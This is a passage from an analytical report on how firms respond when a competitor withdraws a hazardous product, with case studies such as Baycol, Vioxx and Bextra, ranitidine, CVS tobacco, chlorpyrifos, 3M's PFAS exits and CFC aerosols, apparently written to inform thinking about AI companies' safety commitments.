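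The Dutch brands also retaliated more strongly against powerful attackers, but less strongly when they were much weaker than the attacker. Contests between large firms of similar size should therefore produce more reactions than the averages suggest. AI executives also think about rivals more than the managers in the interviews did. For example, Anthropic's published policy sets out what it would do if its competitors contained catastrophic risk and what it would do if they did not.

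Steenkamp and colleagues, however, found weaker reactions to both promotions and advertising in more concentrated categories, those with fewer brands, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. They estimated that having ten fewer brands in a category weakened the promotional response to a promotion by about a quarter of its average strength. One explanation is that firms in concentrated markets earn higher margins and have more to lose from a price war. The data covered only leading brands, so the high rate of passivity does not come from small firms that nobody watches.

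Firms may react more as rivals move closer to their position, but only up to a point. According to Andrevski's summary of newer research with Goudarzi and Ahmadi, firms made a greater number and variety of competitive moves when rivals came moderately close. When rivals came extremely close, firms simplified their moves and began to adapt their strategy instead of escalating.

Andrevski and three colleagues examined more than 800 decisions that nine professional basketball coaches made during 15 games, in which each coach had a single rival in full view. *How to Avoid Myopic Competition*, from Smith School of Business, reports that only 23 percent of the decisions aimed to affect the opponent, while 74 percent aimed to improve how the coach's own team played. Nine coaches making quick tactical choices are a small and unusual sample, but they show that people can watch a rival constantly and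 still act mostly for internal reasons.

The objection is therefore strongest on awareness. Leading AI companies will rarely miss a competitor's public move, so they probably ignore each other less often than supermarket brands do. But a company that notices a safety move can follow it, exploit it or wait. None of these studies covers firms that gave up sales to reduce harm. They also leave out a motive to react that price cuts don't create, which is that one firm's safety move may suggest its rivals' products have the same hazard, as can happen with vehicle recalls and abandoned drug trials.

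## When one firm's hazard is news about its rivals' products

If a company stops selling a drug because it damages the heart, other companies whose drugs work the same way have reason to suspect that theirs also damage the heart. Outsiders can draw the same inference, so regulators may review every similar product, lawyers may look for patients who took one, and doctors may stop prescribing the whole class. The more alike the products are, the stronger the pressure on the other companies should be.

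But the rival also has one competitor fewer, which is a reason to stay. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, sets these two effects against each other in a model of companies that develop drugs. A company continues with a project if

p × V − c > R

where p is the chance that the drug succeeds, V is the payoff if it does, c is the cost of continuing and R is what the company could earn by doing something else. A competitor's failure raises V if both drugs were for the same disease, and lowers p if both worked in the same way.

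Suppose a drug project costs $20 million to finish and has a 30 percent chance of earning $100 million, and the company has no better use for the money. The project is worth $10 million on average. Then a competitor's drug for the same disease fails, which raises the potential payoff to $130 million. If the two drugs work differently, the chance of success stays at 30 percent and the project is now worth $19 million. If they work the same way and the chance drops to 15 percent, the project loses $0.5 million on average and the company should stop.

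### What drug developers do when a competitor's trial fails

To find out which effect is stronger, Krieger followed 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease, and phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He compared how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a competitor's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no such recent news.

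| How the failed drug resembled the company's own | Change in the rate of dropping the project |
|---|---|
| Same biological target, same disease | +109% |
| Same biological target, different disease | +17% |
| Different biological target, same disease | No detectable change |

A cancer drug from Incyte failed in 2018. NewLink Genetics then cited that failure when it stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of its own drug for that target.

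Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time, which would look like a response. But Krieger found that companies did not drop more projects in the months before the competitor's announcement. His findings also barely changed when he looked only at young projects, most of which could not yet have had results of their own. So the news itself probably caused most of the increase.

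Even with this doubling, more than four in five of the closest competitors carried on. Companies officially dropped an average of about 1.2 percent of projects per quarter. At that rate, a 109 percent increase means that about 5 percent of the closest competitors stop within six months, instead of 2.4 percent. Krieger also tried a broader definition that includes projects that had quietly stalled. That raises the average to 4 percent per quarter, and the same increase would mean that about 16 percent stop within six months, instead of 8 percent. On either definition, the effect was gone after about six months.

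Abandoning a doubtful drug in trials is also easier than withdrawing an approved one, because the company saves the cost of further trials instead of losing sales. Companies also respond less to others' failures when they have more evidence of their own. Those with projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, did not respond to phase II failures on those projects. A firm that has sold a product for years may be even harder to persuade.

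There is also some evidence that companies exploit their rivals' failures. When few companies were developing drugs for a disease, the failure of one company's drug made the others significantly less likely to abandon theirs if those drugs had a different target. A rival's exit is worth more to the remaining companies when there are fewer of them.

### Why car recalls come in clusters

In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,117 US car recalls over 48 years and found that 73 percent came in clusters. On average, a cluster's first recall came after 16 days without any, and 7.6 more followed it over 34 days. This clustering may be weaker evidence than it first appears that firms follow each other's safety moves.

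They used a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. In a simple form, the rate of recalls at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the rate that would apply anyway and each tᵢ is the date of an earlier recall by another firm. Every such recall raises the rate by θ, and ω sets how fast the increase fades. The model can then separate recalls that start a cluster from recalls that an earlier one seems to have set off.

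Only 81 of the 266 clusters, or 30 percent, included a later recall of the same component as the first. We would expect more if carmakers were learning about their own cars from each other, because a brake recall would then lead to more brake recalls. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) gives an example from 2017, when Ford recalled vehicles for leaky fuel tank valves and, within days, Honda recalled some for a fuel tank problem and Chrysler for an oil hose.

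Mukherjee and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that a firm that already knows about a defect can gain by waiting for a competitor to announce a recall first. The first recall in a cluster cost a firm up to 67 percent more on the stock market than a later one did. The firm gains most by following a competitor with a good reputation. ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021) reports that 31 percent of Toyota's recalls set off a cluster, compared with 5 to 9 percent for other firms.

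The researchers had to infer the delay, because the US road safety regulator did not require carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect. A Toyota recall might also prompt other firms to recheck their cars and find unrelated faults. But 34 days leaves little time to find a new defect, investigate it and announce a recall, so hiding seems the better explanation for most of the recalls in a cluster.

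On that reading, the first recall leads other firms to act sooner, but they would have acted anyway. Repairing cars a few weeks earlier can still save lives, but it doesn't count as matching. Recalls would also fail the counting rules because US law already requires carmakers to recall vehicles with known safety defects.

### Baycol and the other statins

On 8 August 2001, Bayer withdrew Baycol, a cholesterol-lowering statin that about 700,000 Americans were taking. The drug could cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can be fatal. CBS News' *Deaths Spur Cholesterol Drug Recall* reported links to 31 deaths in the United States and at least nine elsewhere.

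Bayer's letter to doctors, *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001), described rhabdomyolysis as a possible effect of every statin, so the withdrawal was also news about five competing drugs: Pfizer's Lipitor, Merck's Zocor and Mevacor, Bristol-Myers Squibb's Pravachol and Novartis's Lescol. Less than two weeks later, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for stronger warnings on all five, according to California Healthline's *Public Citizen Asks FDA for Stronger Warning on Statin Drugs*. None of the four companies withdrew its drugs.

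*Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* used insurance claims from 252,460 patients in 11 US health plans to compare how often patients on different cholesterol drugs were hospitalized for rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, between 1998 and mid-2001. Patients who took Lipitor, Pravachol or Zocor alone had about one case for every 23,000 years of treatment. Patients who took Baycol alone had one for every 1,900 years, about twelve times the rate. The study found only 24 cases, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

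The other companies had reason at the time to keep selling their statins. Bayer's letter noted that doctors had reported the condition more often with Baycol than with other statins, and FDA physicians told people on the other drugs not to panic. If all the companies had withdrawn their statins as Bayer did, millions of patients would have lost a treatment that prevents heart attacks.

No rival matched the Baycol withdrawal, and nobody compelled the rivals to change. Pink Sheet's *Baycol Withdrawal Gives Boost To Pravachol; Will Crestor NDA Be Affected?* reports that Pravachol gained market share in the first days after the withdrawal. The case therefore counts as a "yes" for exploitation, but a weak one, because patients who lost Baycol had to take something else.

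### Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a long trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other serious cardiovascular events as patients on a placebo. Vioxx belonged to a class called COX-2 inhibitors, which companies had developed to relieve pain with less risk of stomach bleeding. Pfizer made the other two on the US market, Celebrex and Bextra, so the withdrawal left it with all of the remaining market.

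Pfizer kept selling both drugs. In December 2004 the FDA announced that Bextra's label would warn of possible heart and clotting risks and carry a stronger warning about skin reactions, according to KFF Health News' *Arthritis Drug Bextra To Include New Warning About Side Effects, FDA Says*. On 6 April 2005 the agency asked Pfizer to stop selling Bextra. Pfizer suspended sales in the United States and the European Union but said it "respectfully disagrees", according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Suspends Sales of COX-2 Inhibitor Bextra at Request of FDA*.

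The FDA's request was voluntary only in form, because two senior agency officials had advised it to begin formal withdrawal proceedings if Pfizer refused (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*). Pfizer also showed no sign of planning to withdraw Bextra on its own. Two days before the decision, it had told analysts that sales of its COX-2 drugs were stabilizing (Pink Sheet, *FDA's COX-2 Safety Plan*). Pfizer therefore did not match Merck's move voluntarily, but withdrew Bextra because the FDA compelled it to.

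Even if Pfizer had withdrawn Bextra by choice, that would have been only a partial match. The Washington Times (2005) reports that pharmacies filled 12.9 million US prescriptions for Bextra in 2004 and 23.8 million for Celebrex. Bextra had about 35 percent of the market that remained after Merck left, and a full match requires half.

Unlike the statin makers, Pfizer could not argue that its drugs did not share the hazard. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all three COX-2 drugs raised the risk of serious heart problems and that the data were insufficient to rank them. In one trial, Celebrex raised the risk 2.5-fold at a lower dose and 3.4-fold at a higher one, but a nearly identical trial found almost no increase.

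Bextra also caused severe skin reactions more often than the other COX-2 drugs. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths from these reactions, and no study had shown that Bextra had any offsetting advantage. In June 2005 the European regulator, EMEA, also cited the skin reactions when it concluded that Bextra's risks outweighed its benefits. So although Merck's withdrawal had led the FDA to review the whole class, the agency removed Bextra largely because of a different hazard.

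Celebrex stayed on the market with a prominent warning about heart risks. The best argument for keeping it was that withdrawal might have moved patients to another drug with the same risk. Large trials had not shown that Celebrex was worse for the heart than older painkillers such as ibuprofen, and Jenkins and Seligman thought it reasonable to assume that nearly all drugs of this kind carried some risk.

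Wolfe (2005), in *Bextra Ban a Good Step, But FDA Should Pull Celebrex Too*, called the decision to keep Celebrex on the market reckless. His organisation, Public Citizen, had petitioned in January to have both Bextra and Celebrex removed, and he cited an unpublished study, finished in 2000, that indicated Celebrex posed a heart risk. The FDA's position was defensible on the evidence of 2005, but the case for keeping Celebrex was much weaker than the case for keeping the other statins.

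### Ranitidine

Ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac, is the clearest match of the four cases. Many companies sold the same molecule, so a fault in one version was likely to affect the others. On 13 September 2019 the FDA warned that some ranitidine contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer. The dates below come from Becker's Hospital Review's *How ranitidine became a probable cancer risk* and an FDA log of recalls.

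| Date in 2019 | Response |
|---|---|
| 19–24 September | Sandoz stops distribution worldwide, then recalls its capsules in the United States |
| 23 September | Dr. Reddy's stops shipments worldwide, and recalls its US products a month later |
| 26 September | Apotex recalls its US products, and GlaxoSmithKline halts distribution in its own markets |
| 30 September – 2 October | CVS, Walgreens, Rite Aid and Walmart stop selling ranitidine |
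| 18 October | Sanofi, which owns the Zantac brand in the United States, recalls it there |
| 28 October | The FDA announces recalls by Perrigo, Novitium and Lannett |
| November–December | Aurobindo, Amneal and Glenmark recall products |

Companies had already recalled most versions of ranitidine by the time the FDA asked every manufacturer to withdraw it on 1 April 2020, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA orders all ranitidine products pulled from the market* (2020). The case therefore counts as a match and a "no" for "compelled" in the United States, assuming the recalled versions made up at least half of sales by companies other than Sandoz.

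It is harder to credit Sandoz with the result. The FDA's warning reached every manufacturer at once, six days before Sandoz acted, so it is an obvious common cause. GaBI Online's *Ranitidine recalls escalate as FDA declares 'unacceptable' levels of NDMA* reports that regulators in Canada, Germany, South Korea and Bangladesh had also asked for recalls early on. By November the FDA was advising companies to recall any ranitidine that would give patients more than 96 nanograms of NDMA a day, so some of the later recalls were responses to official advice, if not to an order.

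Pharmacies probably influenced manufacturers as well. When Apotex recalled its tablets, the FDA had no information about the plans of nine other companies approved to make similar ones, according to Citeline's *Apotex First In US To Recall OTC Ranitidine Tablets*. Within a week, four large retailers had stopped selling the drug, so a manufacturer had far less to gain by keeping its product on the market. Sanofi at first recalled Zantac only in Canada, at regulators' request, and recalled it in the United States about two and a half weeks after the first of those retailers stopped selling the drug.

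Rivals' responses here depended on how similar their drugs were, much as in Krieger's data. Some versions of nizatidine, a chemically similar heartburn drug, also contained NDMA, and Mylan and Amneal recalled theirs in early 2020. The FDA found no NDMA in Pepcid, Prilosec and several other heartburn drugs, so their makers had no reason to withdraw them.

### Tylenol's sealed packages

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles in early October. Its main rivals included Bristol-Myers (Excedrin), American Home Products (Anacin) and Sterling Drug (Bayer aspirin). They had no known poisoned bottles, so they had little reason to copy the recall. But many competing products shared Tylenol's fault, because a poisoner could have opened them just as easily.

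Johnson & Johnson presented a new package with three seals on 11 November. Six days earlier, the FDA had published a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines, with the first deadlines in February 1983. Rivals sealed their packages too, but the rule applied to all of them.

Strictly, the new package should not count as a safety move, since Johnson & Johnson announced it after the rule. If it does count, on the grounds that the company must have begun work on it earlier, then no rival matched it before the rule, and rivals changed their packages because the rule required it. Some might well have sealed their packages anyway, because customers were frightened of the whole product category, but the rule came too quickly for anyone to find out.

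### When staying on the market was justified

| First move | Did rivals' products share the fault? | Outcome | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol packaging, 1982 | Yes | Unanswered before the rule | Yes |
| Baycol, 2001 | Mostly not | Unanswered | No |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Probably | Unanswered | Yes |
| Ranitidine, 2019 | Yes | Matched | No |

Companies did not always follow when a competitor withdrew a product with much the same hazard as their own. Pfizer did not follow, as it would have given up drugs that accounted for almost 37 million prescriptions a year and it still had places to sell them. The ranitidine makers did follow, but they were already losing their largest retailers.

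An unanswered move isn't always a failure of caution. Other statin makers kept selling their drugs after Bayer withdrew Baycol because those drugs were much safer, and withdrawing them would have done harm. A count of how often rivals copy precautions they ought to copy should therefore exclude Baycol, which lowers the unanswered share in this small group from three in four to two in three.

A company can justify keeping its product on the market if the product causes the harm much less often, as most statins did, or if customers would only switch to something equally dangerous, as Pfizer's defenders could argue about Celebrex. Ranitidine's makers had neither defence, because NDMA built up in the drug itself as it aged, faster in the heat, and patients with heartburn could buy Pepcid in the same shop.

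## When customers can move to whoever still sells

When a company withdraws a product, its customers may still want it. If another company has spare capacity, they can buy from that company instead, and the hazard persists. The displacement rate is the share of the withdrawing company's lost sales that its rivals pick up.

Suppose a company stops selling 1,000 tonnes of a chemical and its rivals sell 800 tonnes more as a result. The displacement rate is 80 percent. If every tonne is equally harmful, total harm falls by the amount that 200 tonnes would have caused. More generally,

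fall in harm = Q × (h − d × r)

where Q is the quantity the company gave up, h is the harm from each unit of its product, d is the displacement rate and r is the harm from each unit of its rivals' product. If r is no higher than h, harm falls at any displacement rate below 100 percent. But if the rivals' product is 25 percent more harmful, a rate of 80 percent cancels the whole benefit, because 800 × 1.25 = 1,000.

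A safer substitute has the opposite effect. Even if every Baycol patient had switched to another statin, cases of rhabdomyolysis among them would have fallen by more than 90 percent.

Supply and demand largely determine the rate. When a small supplier leaves a market for a standard product, the rate is roughly

d = s / (s + e)

where s is the percentage by which rivals raise output when the price rises by 1 percent, and e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If s is 4 and e is 1, the rate is 80 percent. Spare capacity makes s large, because rivals can produce more without charging much more. The rate is lower if customers can easily do without the product.

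### CVS and cigarettes

The US pharmacy chain CVS announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and on 3 September it removed tobacco from more than 7,800 stores in 47 states. By 2017, none of the other four largest US pharmacy chains had done the same, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*, a study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Other shops gained some of CVS's smokers, but there is no sign that a main rival expanded to win them, so the case counts as a "no" for exploitation.

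Smokers could buy the same cigarettes at a petrol station or supermarket, so we might expect a displacement rate close to 100 percent. *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) tested this in two ways. The first test followed 8,952 households that scanned their shopping for a market research firm and had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco. A household counted as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months during the following year.

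| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 19% |

The CVS-only households bought fewer cigarettes to begin with, so more of them might have stopped anyway. After adjusting for this and for differences such as income, the researchers found that CVS-only households were 38 percent more likely to stop than households that bought only elsewhere (95 percent confidence interval: 6 to 81 percent). Households that had used both CVS and other shops, and so already had another place to buy cigarettes, were no more likely to stop.

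A comparison with the previous year gave a similar result. The share of CVS-only households that stopped rose from 17 to 27 percent, while the share among all other households stayed at 12 percent. But the later group included only 94 CVS-only households, so the increase amounts to about nine households.

The second test used sales data from 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the retail market, and from Colorado, Oregon and Washington, which had no CVS stores. Purchases per smoker did not drop immediately in the CVS states, but they then fell by another 0.14 packs each month relative to the other three states. Over eight months, this meant about five fewer packs per smoker. Polinski and colleagues estimated the total reduction at 95 million packs, or 1 percent of sales in the CVS states.

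The study does not report a displacement rate, but its figures allow two rough estimates:

- **From households:** CVS-only households bought about a quarter of the packs that CVS sold to the panel. Among those that bought at least three packs, who accounted for most of that quarter, the share that stopped rose by 20 percentage points. About 5 percent of CVS's sales therefore disappeared, and the displacement rate was about 95 percent.
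- **From states:** CVS sold about 3.4 percent of the cigarettes the panel bought. If total sales fell by 1 percent, nearly a third of CVS's sales disappeared, and the displacement rate was about 70 percent, or somewhat higher if CVS's share was larger in those 13 states.

The household estimate misses people who smoked less without quitting. The state estimate includes the effects of other changes, such as the anti-smoking campaign CVS launched at the same time. CVS removed its cigarettes in a single day, so the gradual decline also suggests that the loss of a shop was not the only cause. CVS funded the study and employed all six authors, which is another reason to prefer the more cautious estimate.

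Even at a displacement rate of 95 percent, Americans would buy about 0.2 percent fewer cigarettes. Smoking kills more than 480,000 people in the United States each year, so if deaths eventually fell in proportion, the move would prevent roughly 800 a year. This calculation is crude, but it shows how a move that competitors don't match can do a lot of good while barely changing the market.

### Chlorpyrifos

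The insecticide chlorpyrifos has been on sale since 1965. On 6 February 2020 its largest manufacturer, Corteva, announced that it would stop production by the end of the year. *Corteva to stop making pesticide linked to kids' health problems* (Polansek, 2020) reported links between chlorpyrifos and low birth weight, reduced IQ and attention disorders in children. Corteva blamed declining sales and still considered the product safe, so its exit does not count as a safety move, but it can still show what happens to the customers.

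Several companies that sold generic chlorpyrifos hoped to gain from Corteva's exit. The president of Gharda Chemicals International said his company was "well prepared to step in" if Corteva could not meet demand, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *As more states try to ban chlorpyrifos insecticides* (2020). A vice president of Drexel Chemical saw potential "to make some real money", Allington reported in *Some Pesticide Makers See Profit in Chlorpyrifos Void*. Iowa State University Extension (2020) listed other chlorpyrifos products that farmers could still buy.

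One generic manufacturer, ADAMA, did decide to stop supplying chlorpyrifos for agriculture before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) effectively banned it on food crops in August 2021, according to the company's *EPA Announces Final Tolerance Rule Revoking All Crop Tolerances*. If Corteva's exit did count, ADAMA's decision would make it partly matched in the United States.

Farmers had plenty of other suppliers, judging by worldwide figures. *Chlorpyrifos Draft risk profile* (2022), published by the European Union's chemicals agency (ECHA), cites a Chinese industry estimate that global use grew from about 10,000 tonnes a year before 2007 to 50,000. ECHA's *Additional information relating to the draft risk management evaluation for chlorpyrifos* reports that China produced about 32,400 tonnes in 2022 and mentions more than 300 suppliers, most of them Chinese. But use in China began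 to grow long before Corteva left, after the country banned five other pesticides, so the increase does not measure how much of Corteva's business moved to other suppliers.

Gharda, one of the remaining companies, reported that its production fell by a third between 2020 and 2023 and that its exports halved. Global sales of chlorpyrifos fell by an average of 10.3 percent a year from 2018 to 2023, when they were about $401 million, according to AgriBusiness Global's *Chlorpyrifos*. Rivals probably picked up many of Corteva's customers, but the market was shrinking as governments restricted the product. The case is a "yes" for exploitation because of what Gharda and Drexel set out to do, though there is little evidence that they succeeded.

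| Date | Legal change |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | On a court's order, the EPA revokes the limits that allow chlorpyrifos residues on food. The change takes effect in February 2022. |
| November 2023 | Another federal appeals court overturns the rule, which makes use on food crops legal again. |
| December 2024 | The EPA proposes to allow use on only 11 food and feed crops. |
| May 2025 | Countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agree to eliminate chlorpyrifos. |
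| October 2026 | The treaty amendment takes effect, with 22 exemptions that last five years. |

The EPA expects its 11-crop limit to cut US chlorpyrifos use by 70 percent from historical levels (EPA 2024). Drexel and another supplier, Loveland, had asked the agency to end their products' other food uses. Gharda, however, refused to cancel some products after the 2021 rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Aims to Cancel Last Food Use Registrations for Chlorpyrifos*. The EPA planned a further decision for 2026, but no final rule appears to have followed.

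The treaty does not bind the United States, which has not ratified it, and India obtained an exemption to keep producing and using the pesticide. COLEAD, an organisation that supports farming in developing countries, says the treaty's expert committee had recommended only seven exemptions. So more than six years after the largest manufacturer announced its exit, farmers in several countries can still legally buy chlorpyrifos.

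### 3M's two exits from PFAS

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly. The American manufacturer 3M used one of them, PFOS, in products such as its Scotchgard stain repellent. 3M also made another, PFOA, and supplied it to DuPont for making Teflon.

On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would phase out its PFOS-based products, which surprised many in the industry, according to Higgins (2003). Minnesota Public Radio (2005) reports that Scotchgard alone brought in $325 million a year. 3M ended most of its production of PFOS, PFOA and related chemicals by December 2000, according to a company document from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. It kept a few uses, such as aircraft hydraulic equipment, until the end of 2002.

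DuPont still needed PFOA after 3M gave up making it, so it began making its own in North Carolina in 2002. 3M's move therefore went unmatched and counts as a "yes" for exploitation, because DuPont expanded into that production. Unusually, the customer took over from its supplier instead of finding another. This displacement affected PFOA much more than PFOS, which was largely a 3M product.

DuPont changed course under pressure from the EPA. The environmental group EWG's timeline, *For 20-plus years, EPA has failed to regulate 'forever chemicals'*, records that the agency fined DuPont $10.25 million in 2005 for failing to report the risks of PFOA. In 2006 the EPA brokered an agreement in which DuPont, 3M and other companies committed to cut PFOA emissions and the amount of PFOA in products by 95 percent by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015.

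The 2006 programme was formally voluntary, but the case is marked "yes" for compelled because DuPont changed only after the regulator intervened. This is a looser use of the term than in the case of Pfizer's withdrawal of Bextra, where the threat of formal proceedings was clearer.

Regulation can also stop new suppliers from taking over. From 2002, the EPA required companies to notify it before making or importing many of the chemicals that 3M had abandoned. According to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, a 2020 rule restricted imports of products containing certain PFAS, which protected companies that had already stopped using them from foreign competition. But manufacturers could still switch to other PFAS, and Bloomberg Government's *3M Still Liable Despite PFAS Market Exit, Attorneys Say* notes that they now make some products with GenX chemicals instead of PFOA.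 How much harm the rules prevented depends on how dangerous the replacements are.

In December 2022, 3M went further and announced it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. These products brought in about $1.3 billion a year, according to Chemistry World's *3M pledges to exit PFAS manufacturing*. The company says it met the deadline.

In *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, credits 3M with starting a trend. It reports that the German company BASF will leave PFAS by 2028 and that the American company Ecolab is also leaving. But ChemSec revealed BASF's plan only in 2025, more than two years after 3M's announcement, and Chemours, which took over DuPont's fluorochemicals business, has stayed in the market. The case is provisionally classed as unanswered, though it could count as partly matched if BASF decided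 earlier. The evidence is too thin to show whether anyone took advantage of 3M's exit.

3M may itself now be buying PFAS from other companies. ChemSec counts about 14,000 3M products that still contain PFAS, which now come from suppliers, and says it cannot rule out that 3M is buying PFAS to replace what it used to make. ChemSec also found that 3M's sales of its own PFAS more than doubled in 2025. Customers may have been stocking up before the deadline. If so, some of the fall in use will come later than the fall in production.

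### Whether the exits were merely convenient

One objection to using these cases is that the companies left when it suited them. If so, the cases are weak evidence of what happens when a company gives up a product it would rather keep. The objection is partly valid, but it applies more to some of the companies than to others.

| Exit | Outcome | Exploited | Compelled | Main pressures on the company |
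|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M, 2000 | Unanswered | Yes | Yes, loosely | Talks with the EPA and evidence of harm |
| CVS, 2014 | Unanswered | No | No | Its new image as a health company |
| Corteva, 2020 (not a safety move) | Partly matched | Yes, weakly | Yes, for a time | Falling sales and new bans |
| 3M, 2022 | Unanswered, provisionally | Unknown | No | Lawsuits and expected regulation |

It fits Corteva best. US demand for chlorpyrifos had fallen to less than 20 percent of its peak in the 1990s, according to PNW Ag Network. *Corteva Announces It Will Cease Production of Embattled Insecticide Chlorpyrifos* (Campbell and Aidala, 2020) points out that the announcement came on the day Corteva had agreed to end sales in California, and less than a week after sales ended in the European Union. Hawaii and New York were also phasing the pesticide out.

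3M's first exit was less voluntary than the company suggested. 3M presented the decision as responsible environmental management and maintained that its products were safe, according to Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001). But the phase-out followed negotiations with the EPA, according to an agency message from May 2000, also from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. 3M had given the EPA data showing that the chemicals persisted in the environment and tended to accumulate. By 2022 it had stronger reasons to leave, and it cited "accelerating regulatory trends", according to Industrial Supply Magazine's *3M to exit PFAS manufacturing by end of 2025* (2022). Expected regulation also influenced companies that gave up CFCs and paint strippers.

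Fortune (2022) reports that 3M's first phase-out set off some 2,000 lawsuits, which could cost the company billions of dollars. A rival might conclude that withdrawing a product looks like an admission of guilt. But staying in the market was also risky. DuPont and Chemours agreed in 2017 to pay $670 million to settle claims by 3,500 people in Ohio.

An exit that is convenient for one company may be unattractive to its rivals. Corteva was moving towards newer products, while Drexel bought generic chlorpyrifos on the open market and could still make money from a declining product. Speaking of 3M's first exit, Scott Faber of the Environmental Working Group told Bloomberg Government that "there will always be another polluter standing by to profit". That describes DuPont's response fairly well, but it is too strong as a general rule, since some demand can disappear with the supplier.

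CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco is the hardest case to dismiss as convenient. It faced no national ban, although San Francisco and Boston had already barred pharmacies from selling tobacco. Retailers that stop selling it can lose as much as 4 percent of their gross sales, according to INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021). Chintagunta and Goli, who did that research, found that short-term gains, such as attracting more non-smokers, did not seem to cover the loss, according to the Foster School of Business's *Unhealthy Sales*.

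CVS could absorb the lost tobacco revenue because it also managed prescription drug benefits, and AJMC reports that earnings from that division offset the loss. A pharmacy chain without such a business would have found it harder to follow CVS and stop selling tobacco.

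## When firms expect regulation or share a reputation

One common reason firms adopt voluntary safety standards is that they expect regulation. A company that expects a law to ban its product gives up little by withdrawing it early, and it may gain some influence over what the law requires. Another common reason is that the public often judges an industry as a whole. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, careful chemical companies had a strong interest in getting careless ones to improve.

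Expecting regulation or sharing a reputation can make signing a standard more attractive to firms than obeying it. Suppose ten equal firms face a possible rule that would cost each of them $10 million. If all ten cleaned up voluntarily, at $2 million each, the chance of the rule would fall by 50 percentage points, saving each firm an expected $5 million. But one firm's clean-up lowers the chance by only 5 points, saving that firm an expected $0.5 million. Each firm therefore does better by signing and leaving the clean-up to the others, as long as the regulator can't tell which firms have cleaned up.

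A dominant firm may clean up anyway. If one company made up half of this industry and had five times the costs, cleaning up would cost it $10 million. But it would also cut the chance of a $50 million rule by 25 percentage points, an expected saving of $12.5 million.

A shared reputation creates the same temptation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points to two further problems. The firms with the worst records may be the most eager to join a self-regulation program, because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection). Once they have joined, they may stop trying if nobody checks (moral hazard).

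### CFCs in spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, also known as Johnson Wax, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines. The company was the fifth-largest aerosol maker in the United States, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

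SC Johnson gave up its market-leading British antiperspirant business, according to the company's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*. It also stopped selling aerosols in several countries where it had no alternative propellant. Another chief executive shouted at Sam Johnson, who ran the company, that Johnson would "ruin" the industry.

Other large consumer goods companies soon followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Federal agencies did not propose a phase-out until October 1976 or ban CFC propellants until March 1978. In the United States, the case is therefore at least a partial match, and it might be a full one if the followers' market shares were known.

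Competitors had good reasons to follow besides SC Johnson's example. Oregon banned CFC aerosols in the same month, a dozen states were considering bills, and customers were turning against the product. Switching could also save money. SC Johnson found that propane and isobutane, among the cheapest gases, worked well as propellants, and says it saved millions of dollars.

SC Johnson's decision applied worldwide, but European governments rejected the American approach, and most of the continent's aerosol firms kept using CFCs until after the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. In January 1989 the British industry still expected to need until the end of the year to phase out non-essential uses (Hansard, 1989). European firms had seen the same example and could buy the same cheap gases, so public pressure and the threat of a ban probably influenced SC Johnson's American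 rivals more than its example did.

Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US producers of CFCs lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban. That loss is weak evidence that European producers exploited the ban. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers mostly sold them close to home. A fall in American output raises Europe's share of the world total even if European firms win no new customers.

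### DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs

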